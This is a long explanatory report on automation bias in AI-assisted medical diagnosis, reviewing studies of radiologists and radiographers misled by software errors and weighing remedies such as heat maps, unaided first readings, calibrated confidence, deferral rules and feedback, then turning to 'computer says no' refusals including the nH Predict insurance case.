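*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) measured both gains and losses in accuracy on X-rays of the hand and arm. The researchers recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers online and gave each three examinations from a set of 21. Participants first said whether they saw anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the program, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

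The program had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It assigned 99.3% confidence to one of its wrong answers. Its answers were judged against the consensus of earlier radiology reports.

| | Program right: accuracy before and after AI | Program wrong: accuracy before and after AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 44.3%, then 57.3% | 59.0%, then 49.4% |
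| Qualified radiographers | 50.5%, then 65.2% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |

Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Weighted by the program's 12 right and 9 wrong answers, the net gain was about 5.6 points, which is surprising because the program was barely better than a coin toss.

The likely reason is that the program and the participants tended to make mistakes on different examinations. Before seeing any AI output, participants gave the right answer 62% of the time on examinations that the program got wrong, but only 49% of the time on those it got right. They therefore had a lot of room to improve where the program was right. A program that made the same mistakes as its users would help much less, even if it were more accurate.

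The students lost about twice as many points to wrong advice as the qualified radiographers did. Both groups' trust in the program fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, although nobody told them the correct answers, so they didn't follow it blindly. The gain from correct advice was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues report no such result for the loss from wrong advice.

An accuracy of 49% on a yes-or-no question is also worryingly low for people who work with X-rays. Many of them took part on a phone, which hides fine detail, and might have relied less on the program if they could have seen the fractures clearly.

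### Cancers that the software missed

Studying errors of omission requires a set of cancers that the software missed. The University of Nottingham group that had compared Lunit's program with British screening readers assembled such a set for *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026). Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They read them first without AI and, six weeks later, with Lunit's marks at the default threshold of 10.

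The set contained 26 cancers that the program had marked and 14 that it had missed. Of the 20 women without cancer, it had wrongly flagged 14.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six. Experience did not protect these readers, whereas false alarms had not swayed Kim's very experienced radiologists.

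By contrast, the readers did better on the 14 healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged. They wrongly suspected most of these women when reading alone but fewer when using the program, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read alone. Only two did so with the program, which had put two marks with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10 on the image.

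Low scores may explain this. A reader who is worried about a shadow may take a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 to mean that the software rates it as low risk. If she dismisses the software's mark for that reason, she is still following the software.

A simpler explanation for both results would be that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, whatever the reason. They would then find fewer of the missed cancers and clear more of the healthy women. All ten read without AI first, so this study, like Cîrlig's, can't separate the program's effect from the effect of seeing the mammograms a second time.

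### What the eye tracking adds

The readers' eyes moved differently when the program was wrong. On the cancers it missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On its false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI.

Secondary accounts disagree about the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie and Pesapane link them to the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues links them to the false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from their paper that also links them to the false alarms and describes them as a sign of a quicker and more superficial look at the false marks.

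These differences are small. Over 30 seconds, 0.47 fixations per second is about 14 fixations, and 0.44 is about 13. One fixation fewer could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but it seems a weak explanation for readers missing nearly half of the cancers they had found before. They may have looked at many of those cancers and decided against recall.

Searching less doesn't always make radiologists less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. The risk is that they miss a cancer in the part they skim. Software can also lengthen the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a small chest X-ray study in which boxes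 around suspected lesions made radiologists take longer, although they reached the lesions sooner.

Some errors clearly come from deferring to the software, because the reader had already found the abnormality. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* gives an example from prostate MRI. A reader with basic experience had given a faint spot a 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. The software detected no lesion there, and the reader lowered the score to 2. A biopsy found cancer. In the same study, sensitivity dropped with AI, particularly among less experienced readers.

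In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was either a program or a radiologist, and a second radiologist made the final decision. The program and the human first readers were about equally sensitive, at 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% when the program had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The second radiologists may have trusted a "normal" result from the program more than one from a colleague. Alternatively, the cancers the program missed may have been harder for anyone to see.

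People defer to human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Replacing a second radiologist with software therefore doesn't introduce deference to a hospital, though a single program can repeat the same mistake for every reader who uses it.

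### How much readers must gain to break even

A large loss on the cancers that the software misses can be acceptable if there are few of them and readers find more of the others. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *L* the number of percentage points of sensitivity that readers lose on those cancers, and *g* the number they gain on the rest. They find as many cancers as before when

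(1 − m) × g = m × L

which gives

g = m × L / (1 − m)

With the 32-point loss from the Nottingham study, the required gain rises quickly:

| Cancers the software misses | Gain needed on the other cancers |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 30% | 13.7 points |

If the software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, readers miss 32 of those that they would have found without it, and must find 32 more among the other 900 to make up for the loss. If it misses 300, they lose 96 and must find 96 more among the other 700.

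Readers may have little room to improve. If they already find 90% of the cancers that the software marks when they read unaided, the software can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points. In that case, readers will find fewer cancers with the software than without it once it misses more than about 24% of cancers.

The miss rate depends on which cancers a study counts. Lunit's program missed 11% of the cancers in the British test set at its default threshold, so the formula would require a gain of about 4 points. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software found 54.1% of the cancers and missed 46%, which would require a gain of 27 points.

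That last figure is misleading, because the human first readers in the Google study found only 43.7% of the cancers. Many of the rest developed later or were invisible at the time. Readers' detection rate can't fall by 32 points on cancers they would rarely have found anyway. The Nottingham readers had found 71% of the cancers the software missed when they worked alone, and lost 45% of those.

The Norwegian figures from Larsen and colleagues allow a better estimate. The sensitivities for the two groups imply that screening found about 737 of the 937 cancers and that the other 200 were diagnosed in the following two years. Transpara gave less than its top score to about 48 of the cancers that radiologists had found. If the radiologists had seen the program's output and missed 45% of these, screening would have found about 22 fewer cancers.

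They could have made up for this only by finding cancers they had originally overlooked. The program gave its top score to about 89 of the 200 interval cancers, so the radiologists would have had to recall about one in four of those women. This assumes a recall would have led to a diagnosis, which isn't certain for a cancer that was still tiny.

In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, so the gains there exceeded whatever the readers lost on the software's misses.

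The formula counts only cancers found, so readers could reach the required gain by recalling far more healthy women. A service would therefore also have to check the change in false alarms, using net benefit or a similar measure.

### From test sets to everyday reading

Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham study had cancer, and the software was wrong about nearly half of the mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of their test suggestions. Such studies need many errors, since ten readers would have to read ordinary screening mammograms for a very long time to come across 14 cancers that the software had missed. But the errors make the overall accuracy figures useless for predicting accuracy in practice. Sánchez treats both studies as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, not as estimates of how much harm it causes in practice.

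The loss on each error could be smaller or larger in a clinic than in an experiment. Frequent mistakes may put readers on their guard, as the falling trust among Rainey's radiographers suggests. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. But the Nottingham readers had little experience working with AI, and might have learned when to distrust it with more practice.

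The rarity of cancer could make omissions more common in real screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard visual search researcher, on the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. He said about 0.4% of North American women who come for screening have cancer.

Readers also have little chance to learn from rare errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 0.6% of them with cancer, using software that misses 10% of cancers and flags 7% of healthy women. The software will raise about 350 false alarms a year but miss only three cancers. She will usually learn within weeks that an alarm was false, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and she may never hear about it. This could explain why the experienced readers in these studies dismissed false marks well but did not make up for missing ones. A loss of 32 points would mean she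 misses about one more cancer a year, which neither she nor her hospital would be likely to notice.

Long use of the software may also change how well doctors work without it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients in the two periods may explain some of the drop. If the drop reflects a loss of skill or care, these doctors would also be less likely to catch what the software misses.

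### Overruling correct advice

Readers also rely too little on the software. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the software's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In Dratsch's experiment, all three groups gave the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms on which the software's suggestion was right.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study that replaced the second human reader with AI on past mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 examinations, mostly because the AI and the first reader disagreed. They overruled many of the AI's wrong recalls, which improved specificity, but they also overruled some recalls of women whose cancers appeared before the next screening or were found at it.

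Those arbitrators were not necessarily careless. In the Norwegian figures, Transpara gave its top score to 11,827 women without cancer and to about 89 who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists see nothing suspicious in a mammogram from this group, the woman's chance of having one of those cancers is below 1%. A radiologist who always overrules the software in these cases will be right more than 99% of the time but will miss all 89 cancers.

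Recalling a random quarter of the group would make up for the estimated loss of 22 cancers, but about 3,000 healthy women would also be recalled. Readers can do better only if they can use something in the image, or a much higher score, to choose which women to recall. The software's advice is especially valuable when a cancer is too faint for a person to recognise, but in that case it looks exactly like a false alarm.

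It is hard to judge readers by how often they override the software. Sánchez points out that readers may almost never override it because they accept its output uncritically or because it is accurate, and may override it often because they are vigilant or tired of false alarms. A hospital can distinguish these explanations only by following the patients on whom the reader and the software disagreed, including those who were not recalled.

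## Reading order, explanations and other attempts to reduce automation bias

Readers rarely hear about the cancers that they and the software both missed, so experience alone is unlikely to eliminate automation bias. Researchers have therefore tried adding heat maps, asking readers to interpret the images before seeing the software's output, hiding part of that output, and writing rules that send each examination to either the software or a clinician.

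### Heat maps

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. Half showed cancer. The radiologists read them first without software, then with a suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a heat map. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category to make them wrong but plausible.

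The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each area of the image contributed to the network's output and colours the areas that contributed most. A radiologist can then check whether the software was responding to a suspicious mass or to a harmless fold of skin.

For half of the altered suggestions, the radiologists saw the category before deciding. For the other half, they decided first and could then change their minds. AuntMinnieEurope gives these results:

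| | Category only | Category and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a wrong suggestion shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct reading to match a wrong suggestion | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that they saw first, and 20.0% once they had heat maps. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heat maps, and still followed about one in six with them.

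These are large improvements, but the heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and practised with a program that was often wrong, and either could have made them harder to mislead. In the raw counts, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were 62% lower with heat maps, but the adjusted estimate from the researchers' statistical model is 44%.

Heat maps may also make planted errors unusually easy to spot. The researchers altered the suggested categories, apparently without altering the network behind them. A mammogram that the network had classified as benign could then appear with a suspicious category and a heat map that showed nothing convincing. When a network makes a mistake of its own, the category and the heat map come from the same faulty calculation, so they will usually agree.

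### A trial in which explanations did little

Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested explanations on software that made systematic errors. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

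AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. Standard AI raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. Systematically biased AI lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to biased AI, but this 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant.

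The two experiments may disagree for several reasons. Jabbour's clinicians were not radiologists, and some may have been unable to tell whether a highlighted patch of lung mattered. Their task was also less suited to heat maps. A breast radiologist can check a coloured spot for a mass, but pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same part of a lung, so highlighting that part does not show which disease is present. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for that kind of mistake.

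Jabbour's trial gives better evidence on whether explanations cause an improvement, because it randomly assigned who saw them and was much larger. But Pesapane's readers and images are closer to those in breast screening. A new trial could settle the matter by showing breast radiologists real software errors and randomly choosing which errors come with a heat map.

Another experiment gives little support for heat maps as a general aid. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, even though the heat maps again came last, so any practice effect would have favored them. These figures cover all the scans, so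 a heat map might still help on the few where the software is wrong.

Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a study of chest X-rays in which some methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 for locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When software misses a cancer, its heat map is unlikely to direct the reader to it, so heat maps probably help least with errors of omission.

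Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, shows the smallest change to the image that would reverse the software's answer. In a randomised experiment with 118 people, counterfactuals did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is harmful when the software is wrong. *The clinician-AI interface* found no counterfactual explanations among the 104 FDA-cleared products it examined, and only one product that showed similar examples from the training data. Most products gave no explanation.

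### Reading first without the software

An unaided first reading seems an obvious precaution, because the radiologist has to search the whole image herself and the hospital has a record of her opinion to compare with the software's. It takes more time, but perhaps not much. If recording an opinion took ten seconds, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would spend about 14 extra hours a year doing so.

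In Pesapane's experiment, however, radiologists who had already decided changed a correct reading to match a wrong suggestion 33.9% of the time. The share of correct readings they gave up may be higher, because some of their first readings will have been wrong already. If they first read 86% of these mammograms correctly, as they did the unaltered ones without AI, they gave up nearly 40% of their correct readings. The 36.1% for suggestions shown first includes cases that a radiologist would have got wrong anyway, so comparing the two figures does not show which order is safer. Even so, the results show that writing down an answer first is weak protection if the reader can change it afterwards.

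Ridley's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography* reports a study of 14 radiologists who saw the software's output while they read mammograms. On average, they found more cancers than when they read without AI, and they did not raise more false alarms. An employee of the software's developer led the study, which did not test whether radiologists do better when they see the output later.

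Reading the images before seeing the software's marks might help most with cancers that the software leaves unmarked. In the Nottingham experiment, readers shown the marks missed many cancers that they had found when reading alone. A reader who has already recorded a suspicious mass at least has to decide to withdraw the finding. Pesapane's experiment tested shifted categories rather than missing marks, so it doesn't show how often readers would withdraw such a finding.

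A service can also withhold the software's output from the readers altogether. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prospective study of tens of thousands of screening examinations in which two people read each mammogram as usual. If both judged it normal but the software flagged it, an arbitrator reviewed the case. These extra reviews found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. Of the extra cancers, 83% were invasive and 47% were no more than ten millimetres across. For comparison, the English screening programme finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women.

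With this arrangement, a "normal" result from the software can't lead a reader to decide against recalling a woman, because the reader never sees it. The software can only add cases for discussion. But the service still needs two readers for every mammogram, plus more arbitration. Arbitrators may also wrongly dismiss the extra cases, as they did in the NHS study of AI as a second reader.

The order in which a radiologist reads the scan and the AI output may also matter in a malpractice case, if jurors ask whether she had formed her own opinion before she saw the software's output.

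### Showing confidence, hiding results and moving the threshold

Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment with false BI-RADS suggestions, has proposed showing users how confident the software is in each result, according to RSNA. Many products don't do this. *The clinician-AI interface* found that a plain yes or no was by far the most common output, so a reader can't tell a borderline result from a clear one.

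A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated. The program that radiographers used in Rainey's study gave one of its wrong answers a confidence score of 99.3%, and a score that high could make a mistake more persuasive.

Another option is to hide predictions in the middle of the range, which made radiologists less accurate in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Readers might take a blank screen as reassurance, so the display would need to distinguish "no result, read as usual" from "nothing found". Even then, in screening, a reader who learns that a result was withheld also learns that the woman's risk is above average, because most women have low scores.

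Hiding AI results also loses some of their benefit. Pesapane compares the Nottingham findings with a study published a week later in the same journal, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. A hospital without a breast specialist might accept some automation bias in return for a higher detection rate.

A service could instead lower the threshold so that the software leaves fewer cancers unmarked. Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds specifically for AI-assisted reading. A threshold that suits software working alone may not suit software that assists a reader, because a missing mark can lead the reader to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have found.

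In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists in Sweden read 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, and six weeks later read them again with software whose threshold was set for ordinary screening. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. For a hospital that wanted the software to help find more cancers, this would be the wrong trade-off, and a lower threshold might have reversed it.

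Lower thresholds put more marks on the screen, though, and readers have to look at them. In the Nottingham experiment, mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none, AuntMinnie reports. Some of the difference may be due to the mammograms themselves, since the software probably puts more marks on difficult ones.

Software can also be used only after the radiologist has written her report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a system that compares the report with the findings a program detected in the image and alerts her only if they differ. In principle, she reads every scan unaided and is rarely interrupted. In screening, most of the alerts would still be false, so she might learn to dismiss them.

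### A rule for choosing between software and clinician

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most patients should go to either the radiologist or the software, not to a radiologist who has seen the software's prediction. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues had already designed a rule for choosing between the two, called CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

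For each patient in a set of past cases, CoDoC needs the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It then works out, for each score, whether the software or the clinician would have done better. It doesn't need access to the images or to the software's inner workings.

Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, 60 of them have cancer, and the service would accept up to 20 extra false alarms to find one more cancer. Suppose also that the software labels every woman in the low group as normal and flags everyone else.

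| Score | Women (with cancer) | Software finds | Clinician finds | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9,000 (6) | 0 cancers, 0 false alarms | 2 cancers, 200 false alarms | Software |
| Middle | 900 (19) | 19 cancers, 881 false alarms | 13 cancers, 100 false alarms | Clinician |
| High | 100 (35) | 35 cancers, 65 false alarms | 31 cancers, 25 false alarms | Software |

In the low group, the clinician finds two more cancers than the software, but with 100 additional false alarms for each, which is too many. In the middle group, the software finds six more cancers than the clinician, but with about 130 additional false alarms for each, so the clinician should decide. In the high group, the software finds four more cancers with ten additional false alarms for each, which is worth it. With decisions divided this way, the clinician and software together find 48 cancers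 with 165 false alarms. The clinician alone would find 46 cancers with 325 false alarms and would have to read every mammogram instead of 9% of them.

Dvijotham and colleagues do the same calculation at every score, *z*, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 for how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. Above the software's threshold, the software says "cancer", so choosing it over the clinician makes a difference only when the clinician would say "healthy". Its advantage at that score is

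λ × P(z and clinician says "healthy" | cancer) − (1 − λ) × P(z and clinician says "healthy" | no cancer)

The first term represents the cancers only the software would find, and the second represents the healthy women only the clinician would clear. Below the threshold, a similar formula compares the false alarms the software would avoid with the cancers only the clinician would find. CoDoC sends the case to the clinician wherever the software's advantage is negative. In the example, accepting 20 false alarms per cancer corresponds to a λ of about 0.11.

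Past cases may include only a handful of cancers at each score, so the estimates can vary a lot by chance. The researchers smooth them by also counting each patient a little towards nearby scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases, but with fewer than 1,000 cases it worked better than searching for the best cut-offs.

The researchers tested the CoDoC rule on the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English centres. The usual two readers and arbitration had found 67.6% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, with a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC sent some cases to those readers and left the rest to the software, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%. The average number of human readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction calculated from these specificities is about 21%.

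Deferral doesn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs, but not the two most accurate. The researchers checked whether any rule based on the score could have improved those two. Even when they allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted the rule to the test answers, there was almost nothing to gain, because deferral helps only in ranges where the clinicians do better than the software.

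All these figures come from decisions that clinicians made before anyone applied the rule. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the work theoretical and says that it did not take place in real clinical settings. In use, radiologists would know that the software had been unsure, and they would see a higher share of cancers, which in the invented example is 2.1% among the deferred women, compared with 0.6% overall.

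A higher share of cancers can change how people read. When the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study read a cancer-rich set without AI, their sensitivity was 81%, against 61% for the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, but their specificity was much lower. A rule that sends difficult examinations to clinicians could therefore be based on a wrong estimate of how they would read them, if that estimate came from ordinary screening examinations.

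The saving in work also depends on letting software decide some cases alone. In the example, the software closes 9,000 cases without a clinician, who would have found two cancers among them. MASAI prospectively tested a more cautious rule, under which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In a simulation described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a human read every mammogram first, and the software replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. This cut second human readings by up to 87%.

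A system that defers fewer cases to clinicians saves them more work. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained a deferral rule that accounted for the uncertainty in its own estimates. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it sent 36% of patients to a clinician, compared with 69% under an earlier method, for the same overall performance.

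In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) added a third option: sending the case to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. They measured accuracy across 14 findings on the 324 X-rays from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
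| Rule with two options (AI, or radiologists alone) | 92.0% |
| Rule with three options | 97.5% |

The three-option rule did just as well when it was given only the finding in question, without the X-ray or the AI's score. Most of the gain may therefore come from a simple policy that a hospital could write on a sheet of paper, such as using AI for one finding and a radiologist for another. The result needs repeating on more patients. Not every radiologist had read every X-ray, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers and treated them as one expert's. These pooled answers may be more accurate than those of the one radiologist on duty. For the two larger sets of X-rays, the researchers had to simulate how people would respond to the AI.

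### Training, records of disagreement and unaided skill

Pesapane and colleagues recommend teaching radiologists how software typically fails and reviewing cases in which the reader and the software disagreed. The advice is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists an introduction, and the radiologists still combined the evidence badly. However, the introduction was short and the radiologists didn't learn how they had done on each case, so regular feedback might work better.

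To give that feedback, a hospital would have to store the radiologist's first opinion, the software's output, the final decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis. It could then count how often the software turned a wrong reading into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Without the first opinion, nobody can tell whether a radiologist who agreed with the software was persuaded by it or already thought the same.

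Errors of omission would accumulate slowly. If software misses about three cancers a year among the women whose mammograms one radiologist reads, ten radiologists would need more than three years to accumulate 100 such cases. A hospital could learn faster by slipping old mammograms with known cancers into the worklist, but this would take up reading time and require safeguards to keep the test results out of patients' records.

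Training has to cover reading without software too. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that trainees may not learn to search an image properly if a program always finds the abnormality first. Even a triage alert gives away part of the answer, because a trainee who opens a scan from the top of the queue already knows that the software has flagged a possible bleed. An unaided first reading would give trainees practice, whether or not it reduces automation bias. A deferral rule might reduce that practice by removing most of the normal images, from which trainees learn what healthy tissue looks like.

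The main evidence that experienced doctors also lose skill is the 2025 Polish study of endoscopists, whose detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points after their centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in workload, staff or patients could have caused some of the fall. If doctors chose when to use the software, they may also have left it off for patients in whom they expected to find less. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had not introduced AI would help rule out changes that affected all of them. The study also doesn't establish that doctors lose skill at reading mammograms, which is a different task from looking for growths with a moving camera.

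A breast screening service could measure the effect on its own readers by randomly assigning some to read without software for one week each month. After a year, it could give everyone the same set of old mammograms to read unaided and compare how many cancers each group found.

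## The "computer says no" problem in medical decisions

Training radiologists to spot software errors helps only if they can act on them. In a "computer says no" situation, a person passes on a computer's decision and can neither explain it nor change it. The British sketch show *Little Britain* made the phrase famous in 2004 with a clerk who typed in people's requests and gave that answer even to reasonable ones.

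In a "computer says no" situation, a clinician may be sure that the software is wrong and still be unable to do anything about it. This differs from automation bias, in which the clinician believes the software or stops checking it. Heat maps and unaided first readings are meant for doctors who trust software too much, so they don't help a doctor who has already decided on a scan but can't book it.

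A clinician can also lack only the information or only the authority needed to challenge the software's result. A radiologist may be free to rewrite a report but not know why the software called the scan normal. A family doctor may know what the software failed to consider but need the hospital's permission to order another test.

### How it arises in imaging

Triage software that moves flagged scans up the queue also moves the other scans down. Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how far. If all scans take about the same time to read, the average wait for an unflagged scan becomes

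new wait = old wait / (1 − f)

where *f* is the share of the radiologists' working time that flagged scans take up. Suppose radiologists are busy 90% of the time, scans wait seven days on average, and the software flags a third of them, so *f* is 30%. The flagged scans then wait about one day and the others ten. A patient with a serious disease and a low score waits three days longer than if the hospital had no software.

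This is most worrying for patients whose symptoms are more alarming than their scans. If the software analyses only the image, as the CheXpert program did, six weeks of coughing and weight loss make no difference to the score.

A "normal" result can do more lasting harm if the hospital treats it as the end of the referral. The patient drops off the hospital's lists without anyone having to decide against a follow-up, and none will happen unless somebody asks for it. A normal result is also harder to explain than an abnormal one, because a program can mark a suspicious spot for the radiologist to check but has nothing to mark when it finds nothing.

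Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a related problem that they call decision substitution. Busy clinicians may adopt the output of software sold as decision support with little or no assessment of their own. They argue that if the software is too complex for any clinician to check its reasoning in the time available, it has replaced the clinician's decision, even if the company calls it decision support.

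Disagreeing with the software also takes more work than agreeing with it. Accepting a normal result may take one click, while overriding it may take a form, a phone call and a written justification. An override also exposes the doctor to blame, because most justified overrides will look like mistakes afterwards. If a patient has a 1% chance of cancer after a normal X-ray, a CT scan may be reasonable, but 99 times out of 100 it will show no cancer and the software will seem to have been right.

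Monitoring could make this better or worse. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that hospitals should track how often radiologists agree with their software. If a radiologist accepts 99% of the results from a program that is only 95% accurate, someone should talk to her. Such a conversation would discourage uncritical agreement, but a manager could use the same figures to question anyone who overrides the software more often than her colleagues.

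### An invented case

A 61-year-old former smoker has been coughing for six weeks and has lost weight. His family doctor thinks he has a 5% chance of lung cancer and refers him for a chest X-ray. The hospital's software flags 80% of patients with lung cancer and gives a normal result to 90% of those without it. The man has a small tumour behind his heart, but the software gives his X-ray a low score.

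| Time | What happens | Who could have intervened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | The X-ray goes to the back of the queue. The referral mentions the weight loss, but the software analyses only the image. | The hospital, by giving patients with worrying symptoms priority whatever their score |
| Day 11 | A radiologist with 80 low-scoring X-rays to sign off confirms the result. | The radiologist, if she had the referral on her screen and time to read it |
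| Day 12 | An automatic letter tells the family doctor that the X-ray is normal and the referral is closed. | The person who wrote the letter template, by adding that a normal X-ray does not rule out cancer |
| Day 14 | The family doctor requests a CT scan. The booking system rejects the request because the X-ray was normal. A clerk can't explain the result or change the booking. | The clerk, if the hospital had given her a radiologist to pass the request to |
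| Day 15 | The family doctor phones the radiology department, waits 25 minutes and gives up. She tells the patient to come back if the cough continues. | The family doctor, by writing to a chest specialist or booking a review appointment |
| Month 6 | The patient coughs up blood, and a CT scan finds a large tumour. | |

The radiologist may have shown automation bias on day 11, but the family doctor did not, because she never believed the result. The clerk had no opinion about the X-ray. A radiologist working without software might also have missed the tumour, but the family doctor would still have got the CT scan if the booking system had allowed it.

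The booking rule ignored the patient's symptoms. After the normal X-ray, he still had about a 1.2% chance of lung cancer, while someone with no symptoms and a 0.2% chance beforehand would have had about a 0.04% chance after the same result.

There may be a good reason for restricting CT scans. If 1,000 patients like him had X-rays in a year, 865 would get normal results, and ten of those patients would have cancer. The hospital would have to do more than 80 CT scans for each extra cancer it found, and it might not have enough scanners. But restricting scans is a decision about resources, which a person could explain to the patient and make differently in his case. The clerk could only tell his doctor that the X-ray was normal.

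### Insurers' refusals and the nH Predict case

The best-documented medical refusals involving algorithms come from American health insurers. These refusals concern whether the insurer will pay for care, and the software doesn't read scans. They are still relevant because a refusal to pay can end a patient's care even when the treating doctor wants it to continue.

The best-known case concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. After a serious illness or injury, a member may need weeks of care in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a program called nH Predict that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

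Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023 and want to represent all members in the same position.

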